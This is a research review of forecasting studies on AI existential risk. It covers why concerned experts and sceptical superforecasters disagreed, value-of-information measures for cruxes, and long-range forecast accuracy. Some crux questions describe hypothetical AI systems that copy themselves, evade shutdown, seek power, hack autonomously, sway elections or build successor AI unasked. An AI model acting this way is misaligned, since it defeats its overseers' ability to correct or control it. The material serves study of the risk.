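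Participants also estimated the probability that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But people within each group disagreed about what such growth would mean for existential risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make existential catastrophe more likely, while eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, since it might show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

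### Different starting points

Some of the arguments were hardly about AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived, so they would find it surprising if humanity survived alongside something much cleverer.

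One concerned participant described the two sides' reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned participant does the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four things on it and each thing has an even chance, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%. Opponents who argue only about the individual probabilities will miss the different assumptions behind these results. In the first method any one safeguard is enough to save humanity, while in the second any one failure is enough to destroy it.

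The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics pointed out how often such arguments fail in a complicated world. Each group would learn more if people who reason as it does changed their minds. For example, the median sceptic said it would make no difference if prominent alignment researchers halved their own estimates.

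These differences in worldview may be the deepest source of the disagreement, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The researchers inferred them from comments and calls, and did not measure anyone's worldview separately from their opinions about AI, so "worldview" could become just a name for whatever the other explanations don't cover. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people also differ over long theoretical arguments in unrelated debates, and whether trust in such arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy.

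### The limits of 22 people

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is weak evidence of how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The tournament's medians are better evidence. People with extreme views may also be unusually hard to persuade. People who put the risk at 2% or 5% might have changed their estimates more, but the study did not include a group like that.

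Recruitment through Open Philanthropy may also have made the concerned group too uniform. Its staff knew who could present the case for concern well, but people in one professional network may share assumptions that other worried researchers would reject. Still, forecasts varied widely within each group. The sceptics' highest final forecast was 20,000 times their lowest, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians, although differences among tiny probabilities may mean little.

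The participants' descriptions of how they would change their minds may not be reliable either. Concerned participants often said that specific new policies would barely alter their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because of policy. The study gives good evidence that eight weeks of organised argument did not bring these participants together. It doesn't show whether years of working together would, or whether a smaller group meeting in person would reach more agreement, and Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing both.

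### Exchange in other settings

Argument can change the views of people who have heard less of it before. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the Harvard event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

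| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The familiarity groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. The pattern is consistent with people responding to an argument mainly when they first hear it. That would help explain why an hour moved newcomers by 12 points while eight weeks hardly moved the 2023 sceptics, who had already spent months on these questions in the tournament.

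The evidence is weak, however. The audience chose to attend, only ten people called themselves experts, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study. The audience also moved towards a speaker's view, which is easier to achieve than agreement between two committed opponents.

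Scientists have more experience with committed opponents. In their version of adversarial collaboration, proponents of rival theories design a study together and agree to publish the result whichever side it favours. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 people from 13 such projects and asked whether they or their opponent had changed their minds. About 34% reported a change and 24% reported none. The other 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, for instance that each theory held under different conditions.

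The 34% is less encouraging beside the AI study than it looks, because the question covered both parties and a "yes" could mean that only the opponent had moved. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished, so the sample leaves out projects that failed earlier. The researchers also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs instead of recording those beliefs at the start.

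Some of this reluctance may have been reasonable. A neutral organiser of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought the results had not warranted it, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Opponents still seemed to gain a good deal from working together. Most participants considered the work better than their usual research, and 27 of the 29 would take part in another collaboration, though nine had reservations.

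*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which opponents did converge. Two camps disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and specifically about whether they overestimate more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Large language models sorted the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined into two. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. People overestimated more when the group was a minority in both the picture and their community, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

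Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration without AI, so the case does not show whether the language models affected the outcome. But the opponents did converge after they received new data from a test they had designed together. The participants in the 2023 project had only each other's arguments and the news. They could not run an experiment on human extinction, but they could say in advance how they would interpret events that will happen much sooner.

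## Could events before 2030 settle the disagreement?

Participants in the 2023 project spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030.

A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. A sceptic might become far more worried if an AI system killed 100,000 people, but if she is almost sure that this won't happen by 2030, she does not expect to learn much by waiting.

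### How much one person expects to learn

Rosenberg and colleagues combine importance and uncertainty in a measure called value of information. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, because her current 20% has to be the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers calculated this last number for their participants the same way instead of asking for it.

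Let r be the risk a person sees now, c the probability of the crux, r₁ the risk if it happens and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. The measure is

VOI = c × D(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀, r)

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), with logarithms to base 10. D(a, b) is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes a expects from announcing a instead of an old forecast b.

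For Alice, D(0.28, 0.20) is 0.0080 and D(0.157, 0.20) is 0.0027. Weighting them by 0.35 and 0.65 gives 0.0045. This number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the value of a perfect crux, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, that value is 0.217. Alice's question therefore gives her 2.08% of what she could possibly learn, about as much as the better questions in the study.

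The maximum depends on how uncertain a person is to begin with. It is 0.24 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already fairly sure of the answer. Percentages of the maximum make the two groups easier to compare, but the same percentage represents much less information for a sceptic.

### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

Because today's forecast is the average of the possible later ones, r = c × r₁ + (1 − c) × r₀. The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of the crux times the probability of catastrophe given the crux (c × r₁) is at most the probability of catastrophe (r).

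A sceptic at 0.1% therefore cannot give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 1%. If she thought such an event had a 30% chance, her estimate today should be at least 0.3%. Ben, at 0.12%, can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching Ann's 20%. Ann is much less constrained, because by the same rule, applied to her 80% chance of survival, she can give up to an 80% chance to dropping to Ben's 0.12%. So Ann and Ben can both think it likely that a question will bring them together only if they expect the answer to lower Ann's estimate.

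The averaging rule also means that a coherent forecaster may expect her forecast to change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average, since she should then have changed it already. One sceptic in the project said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change his forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. He then realised that his forecast must be too low and decided to multiply it by ten.

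People can, however, expect their opponents' forecasts to change. Earlier, Ann gave an 80% chance that developers would build systems far more capable than people and a 25% chance of extinction if they did. Suppose that Ben accepts her 25%, that both see a 0.02% risk if nobody builds such systems, and that Ben puts the chance of their being built at only 0.4%. Their overall forecasts of extinction are still 20% and 0.12%, but they will agree completely once they know whether the systems exist. Ann expects Ben's forecast to average 20% at that point, and Ben expects Ann's to average 0.12%. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average.

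The 2023 data show a milder version of this. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated how much the sceptics would learn about AI's dangerous abilities, using the concerned group's probability that such abilities would appear. The median value rose about 120-fold. Two people who differ this much about an event could reasonably bet on it, whatever they think of each other's arguments.

### Whether a gap will close

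Two people can both learn something from the answer to a question and end up disagreeing more. The researchers therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, which is how much two people disagree now minus how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer.

The researchers measure the disagreement between forecasts p and q by adding D(p, q) and D(q, p). The sum simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities times the difference between their log-odds, so it reflects both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of the odds. To weight the two possible answers to the crux, they use a single probability, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means the pair should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

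For the best shared crux, participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. For the median pair on this question, the concerned participant Yael and the sceptic Blake (both aliases), the calculation runs as follows.

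| | Yael's risk estimate | Blake's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on the study's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Yael thought a positive finding 31.5% likely and Blake 15%, which combine to 22.17%. Using that probability, the expected disagreement is 0.466, a reduction of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same percentage to the 22.7-point gap and say that it should shrink to 21.48 points. This slightly overstates the expected narrowing, which is about one point, because averaging the gaps directly in percentage points gives 21.7.

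Even that one point depends on the combined probability, which neither person holds. Yael expects the study's best near-term crux to leave her own estimate unchanged on average and Blake's almost unchanged, so she expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake, the sceptic, thinks the dangerous finding is less likely than Yael does, so he expects her estimate to fall to 21.1% on average and the gap to shrink to 20.9 points.

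Yael and Blake would also move in the same direction on this crux, rather than meeting in the middle as "convergence" suggests. Both would become more worried after a positive finding and less worried otherwise. The gap is expected to narrow mainly because the finding probably won't come, and Yael, who starts out more worried, has more room to become less worried.

### What the participants found

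Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. Participants considered four questions more carefully, for about an hour each. Of the resulting 37 questions, 36 should have answers by 2030. The exception, about explosive economic growth by 2070, was the most informative question for the concerned group, but its answer will come too late to help settle the disagreement soon.

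The table gives a selection of median forecasts. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
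| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment exists | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
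| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI autonomously and intentionally sways a democratic election | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 20.9% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or over $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
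| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| An enforced international pause on AI research lasts six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

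No single event on the full list would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk above 1.3% or lower the median concerned participant's below 2%. The event that would raise the sceptic's estimate most is a pair of escalating AI disasters, the second of which kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $10 billion of damage. So even the most dramatic events would leave the two groups' estimates far apart.

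Each group's strongest crux was whether its own peers would change their minds. The question about superforecasters scored 1.15% of the maximum for the sceptics, and the question about alignment researchers scored 2.43% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' views as a sign of what will have happened by 2030, rather than planning to follow them blindly. That is reasonable, but it makes these cruxes less helpful than they look. If a sceptic would worry more if other superforecasters did, someone still has to find out what would worry those superforecasters.

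Asking whether peers will change their minds can even be expected to widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower his estimate to 15% if the alignment researchers halved theirs and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at a ten-millionth of 1%, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Combining both participants' probabilities gives an expected increase in disagreement of about 10%, because Claire thought the researchers were very unlikely to change their minds. Using only Riley's probabilities, the expected change is zero.

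Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They asked whether

- US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030,
- the government would require testing before deployment,
- AI would write five published review articles and five leading apps,
- concern about AI would divide along party lines,
- four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate instrumental convergence in AI systems, and
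- at least 40% of a panel of biologists and other scientists would expect this of most sufficiently intelligent agents.

Several of these come up often in public arguments about AI. Participants' brief notes suggest why they mattered so little. Growth of 4% has precedents, and many participants saw no clear link between growth and AI risk. Both groups cared about whether AI systems seek power, but the question about published papers seems to have failed because of its wording. One participant thought a demonstration of power-seeking would not be very hard to produce, and another had already reviewed a paper that claimed one.

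Some questions were better cruxes for individuals than the group medians suggest. When the researchers picked the best question for each individual, its median value rose to 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. But the best question varied from person to person. The question about copying, resources and shutdown, which participants answered once quickly and once at length, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents. The other 72 pairs were spread across 21 questions. Two opponents may therefore find a crux that would narrow their disagreement, but it would probably do little to narrow another pair's.

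Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that large disagreements may rarely have a single strong crux, since people who had one would already disagree less. The example of Ann and Ben shows that this need not be true, because two people can agree about what an event would mean and still differ enormously about how likely it is. For events before 2030, however, the participants seldom differed that much about likelihood, and they disagreed more about what the events would mean for the rest of the century.

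### How reliable are the conditional forecasts?

Both measures depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and the participants seem not to have known this very precisely. They answered the question about two escalating AI disasters twice. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the disasters would raise her estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which meant that the disasters would lower the estimate instead. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

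Forecasts about US policy raise similar doubts. In the quick version, the median sceptic gave a 15% chance that the US would implement at least four of 12 policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the longer version, which required at least five of the same 12, the median was 50%. Implementing at least five cannot be more likely than implementing at least four, so at least one median was badly off. We should expect forecasts to change somewhat when people think for longer, but differences this large could easily reorder a list of cruxes whose values are mostly below 2%.

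The researchers tested how much the ranking depended on who took part by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the participants. The concerned group's leading questions stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the superforecaster question ranked above each rival question in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many lower questions was mostly noise.

Participants may also have read the same words but imagined different events. When asked to suppose that an AI system resists being switched off, a worried person may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic pictures a minor laboratory incident that only technically meets the definition. They would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same event. More precise wording reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

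A conditional forecast does not separate an event's effects from what forecasters infer from the event. New AI regulation might reduce the risk, but a forecaster who learns that governments have passed it may infer that something alarming happened first. Most participants seem to have taken such clues into account, so someone who says that a law would raise her estimate of the risk may still support the law.

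Finally, the researchers asked about one event at a time. Several surprises together might shift people's views much more than any one of them would, but nobody can use these data to estimate by how much. Adding up the separate effects would count the same information more than once, because if AI can evade shutdown, it can probably also write and deploy its own software.

### Asking experts for better questions

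The 250 ideas yielded only modest cruxes, but a more systematic search might do better. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes such a search by the Forecasting Research Institute, which interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event in the chain had happened. The result is a tree whose branches show how the risk estimate changes as events unfold.

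The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions for 2030, 2050 and 2070, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answers would change their views. They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

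The best question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, was worth 6.3% of the maximum. The best question for 2030, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take important freedoms away from many people in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best question from the platforms was worth 0.28%.

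The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose popular questions are usually interesting for their own sake and were never meant to predict extinction. The finding is still useful, because it suggests that forecasting the most popular questions teaches people little about the risk they most want to understand. A larger share of the experts' questions concerned alignment and concrete harms from AI, while the platforms' questions focused more on the pace of AI progress.

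However, "informative" here describes how much eight people said they would change their minds, often after considering each question only briefly. One or two of them may also have had a large effect on the averages. The two camps again tended to value different questions. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, whereas experts also gave weight to questions about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. Each side can learn more from better questions without the two sides having a shared test.

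### Can language models find the cruxes?

Interviewing 24 people and writing 75 precise questions takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models might do some of it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests the related question of whether models can predict what their own forecasts will depend on.

They define a crux a little differently, as a factual question on which a model's forecasts of the same event disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. To find cruxes, they had a model forecast an event many times, compared the forecasts in pairs, and extracted the facts on which each pair disagreed. They then compared these cruxes with those a model named beforehand and those it extracted from a single forecast.

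The cleaner of their two tests used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. A model forecast each game nine times, each time using one of three scouting reports on each team. The same model, given all the reports, had to predict where the forecasts would differ. For one game it suggested free-throw performance, but the forecasts actually differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The second test used 15 events from Metaculus. In that test, the model naming cruxes was given only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web.

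In both tests, the cruxes named in advance matched the actual ones less often than a random shuffle would have. For the shuffle, the researchers pooled the two lists, grouped paraphrases together, and reassigned the items to the lists at random. This is a demanding comparison because it shows how much the lists would overlap if they came from the same source. Falling below it means that the predicted and actual cruxes were largely about different things, not that the predictions were worse than blind guesses. Extracting cruxes from a single forecast worked better but still missed many.

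The models also didn't always disagree about what mattered most. Two forecasts can differ over a minor statistic because one model misread a report. Another benchmark, CruxBench, avoids this problem by measuring how far the answer to a model's chosen crux moves a prediction market. According to Reber and colleagues, the strongest model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for a method that picks a moment at random.

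None of this evidence is about people or existential risk. But the 2023 participants also named their cruxes in advance, and policy news then changed some participants' views more than they had expected. Researchers could use the method that worked for the models rather than asking people what would change their minds. They would collect written reasons from many forecasters working separately, compare the reasons in pairs, and write questions about the facts on which they differ.

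### What can be known before the deadlines

As of October 2026, the deadlines for the 2023 questions are more than three years away, and any question answered early must have the answer "yes". At least seven of the questions, including the superforecaster question, depend on surveys, contests or statistics that will not exist until about 2030.

Whether an event counts as a "yes" depends on the question's exact wording. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's computers, that alone would not settle the question about copying, resources and shutdown. METR or a similar project would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or close simulations. If evaluators disagreed, a panel would try to establish what most of them believed.

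The same incident could easily settle the question about developers disabling an AI system. That question requires only that a system costing at least $10 million to develop shows one of several kinds of power-seeking behaviour, including autonomous hacking, and that its developers then try to disable or destroy it. After a "yes", the median concerned participant would be at 30% and the median sceptic at 0.20%. By their own account, such an incident would leave the sceptics almost as unworried as before.

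The mathematics question sets a condition that is hard to meet and would do little to settle the disagreement. It requires a solution to the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Open Philanthropy researchers would also have to judge that AI supplied the key pieces, so a company's announcement of a proof would not be enough. A confirmed solution would slightly reduce the median concerned participant's estimate, to 20%, and leave the median sceptic's at 0.12%.

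A positive finding on copying, resources and shutdown would matter more than the expected one-point narrowing suggests. It would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, and leave the median concerned participant's at 25%. The gap would hardly change in percentage points but would shrink by about 40% in log-odds, far more than it did in the tournament or the 2023 debates. The expected narrowing is small largely because the sceptics thought the finding so unlikely.

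If the finding doesn't come, the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose Yael thought that, in each year it hadn't yet come, the finding had the same chance of coming. If it had still not come by the end of 2026, she should lower the chance that it will come by 2030 from 31.5% to about 18%, and her estimate of catastrophe from 22.9% to 21.4%. Her estimate would reach 19.4% only at the deadline. An onlooker who counted only the questions with early answers would miss this gradual fall. He would see a series of "yes" answers, most of which raise the estimates, and conclude that the worried side was winning even if events were unfolding exactly as the sceptics expected.

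The answers will also test how well the two groups forecast, sometimes on questions that neither considers relevant to the risk. The concerned group's median forecast was an 80% chance that the US would require testing before deployment, and the sceptics' was 10%. If the US does so by 2030, these forecasts will have Brier losses of 0.04 and 0.81 respectively. If it doesn't, the losses will be 0.64 and 0.01. Either way, one group will have been much closer, but the median member of each group said that the answer would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at all.

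## Does accuracy on short-run questions show whom to believe about 2100?

Even if neither side would change its forecast after losing on a short-run question, an onlooker might change theirs. If Ben keeps forecasting the next few years better than Ann, it seems reasonable to give his 0.12% more weight than her 20%.

Accuracy on short-run questions shows whom to believe about 2100 only if it reflects skill rather than luck, and if that skill carries over to distant and unprecedented events. People with good records must also give different forecasts for 2100 from people with bad ones. Otherwise, knowing who is skilled gives us no reason to prefer one forecast over another.

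### The 38 answered questions

By September 2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The questions could therefore identify weak forecasters, but they did not separate superforecasters from experts, the groups whose disagreement matters here.

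The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
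| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The four outcomes were not independent, since the same advances in language models probably raised all of them. If they had been independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Treating them as a single surprise gives a ratio closer to 2.5, which would move someone from even odds to about 71% in favour of the experts.

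That 71% applies to the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, not to their view of extinction. Disagreement about timing explains at most about half of the gap on extinction, so the gap would not close even if the missed benchmarks completely changed the superforecasters' minds about AI progress.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts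 might therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect new technology to arrive quickly, although the experts on the two subjects were presumably different people.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

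Someone could take this as a reason to pool Ann's and Ben's forecasts instead of choosing between them, but the result depends on how they are pooled. The arithmetic average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. The 38 questions cannot show which method is better for probabilities this far apart.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates deserve more trust.

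Researchers could easily have missed a weak relationship between forecasting skill and risk estimates. In a sample of 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, and the threshold is higher if some people drop out. Accuracy on a few dozen questions is also a noisy measure of skill. Suppose 30% of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.28 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as about 0.15 on average, and researchers would miss it about half the time. On the same assumption, they would detect a true correlation of 0.5 at least 95% of the time. The result therefore counts equally against the claim that the worried are simply bad forecasters and the claim that the sceptics are, though either group could still be modestly more skilled than the other.

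The choice of questions adds to the noise. Many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why the simple rules did so well. If one person gives a 2% chance to each of 30 events, another gives 4%, and none of the events happens, their total Brier losses differ by only 0.036. On the olympiad question alone, the losses for forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% differ by 0.12, more than three times as much. A participant's rank could therefore depend mainly on a few surprises, several of which had the same cause.

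Quiet questions also favour people who give low probabilities to everything, whether or not they understand the subject. If these people also gave low estimates of extinction, the quiet questions should have produced a correlation in the sceptics' favour. The AI questions may have had the opposite effect. A correlation near zero could therefore be the result of two effects cancelling out. A different mix of questions might have produced a positive or negative correlation from the same participants.

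*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems capable of subjective experience, found a similar lack of correlation when it compared participants' own beliefs with a different kind of accuracy, how well they predicted their peers' answers. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. The better predictors did tend to expect the number of digital minds to grow faster once the first ones existed. In the 2022 tournament, however, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Being good at predicting one's peers does not seem to go with one outlook across different subjects.

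More tournament questions will have answers in 2030, and some of them could separate the groups better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. As with human survival, an onlooker learns much more from the unlikely answer.

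### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet. Researchers can study whether forecasting skill extends over decades on other subjects, but they have little evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a well-designed experiment would take at least ten years to produce results, and that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few striking successes or failures. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, or depend on statistics that nobody collects anymore.

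Comparisons of experts with skilled generalists are also scarce. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviews the studies its writers could find and reports that forecasters and health professionals were about equally accurate in the best one. It also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That figure came from the most successful method of combining forecasts in one research project, so it partly reflects the method and not only the forecasters' skill.

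The longest useful test comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once 25 years had passed since the second round. The 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

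Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other participants, who were highly educated generalists, with an average Brier loss of 0.034 compared with 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists' loss rose from about 0.02 for five-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones, but they still did better than the generalists. On borders, though, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's accuracy fell faster with time.

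This is evidence that expertise can help over 25 years, though Tetlock and colleagues had chosen questions they thought forecasters had a fair chance of answering well. The samples were tiny, people spent about a minute on each country, and a scale with steps of ten percentage points led them to answer zero 65% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may do better on proliferation because the engineering requirements for a bomb are better understood than the political causes of border changes. Extinction from AI depends both on technical capabilities and on how people and institutions respond, so it is hard to say whether it is more like proliferation or border changes.

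The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average forecasts:

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists scored better for the first two periods. But those scores don't help anyone choose between the groups' forecasts for 2047 or 2097, which were almost the same. In the AI dispute, the groups agree about much of the near future and disagree about 2100, so short-run results often don't show which group is more skilled, and an onlooker learns little from them about 2100.

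The specialists' lead on nuclear war is also fragile. If the annual risk had been 5%, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war would still have been 28%. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier loss would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, reversing the ranking. They warn that one catastrophe can discredit the forecasters with the best records if those forecasters considered it unlikely. This warning applies to superforecasters, who gave lower estimates than experts for most of the catastrophes in the 2022 tournament.

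### How AI forecasts have changed

In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys that ask AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

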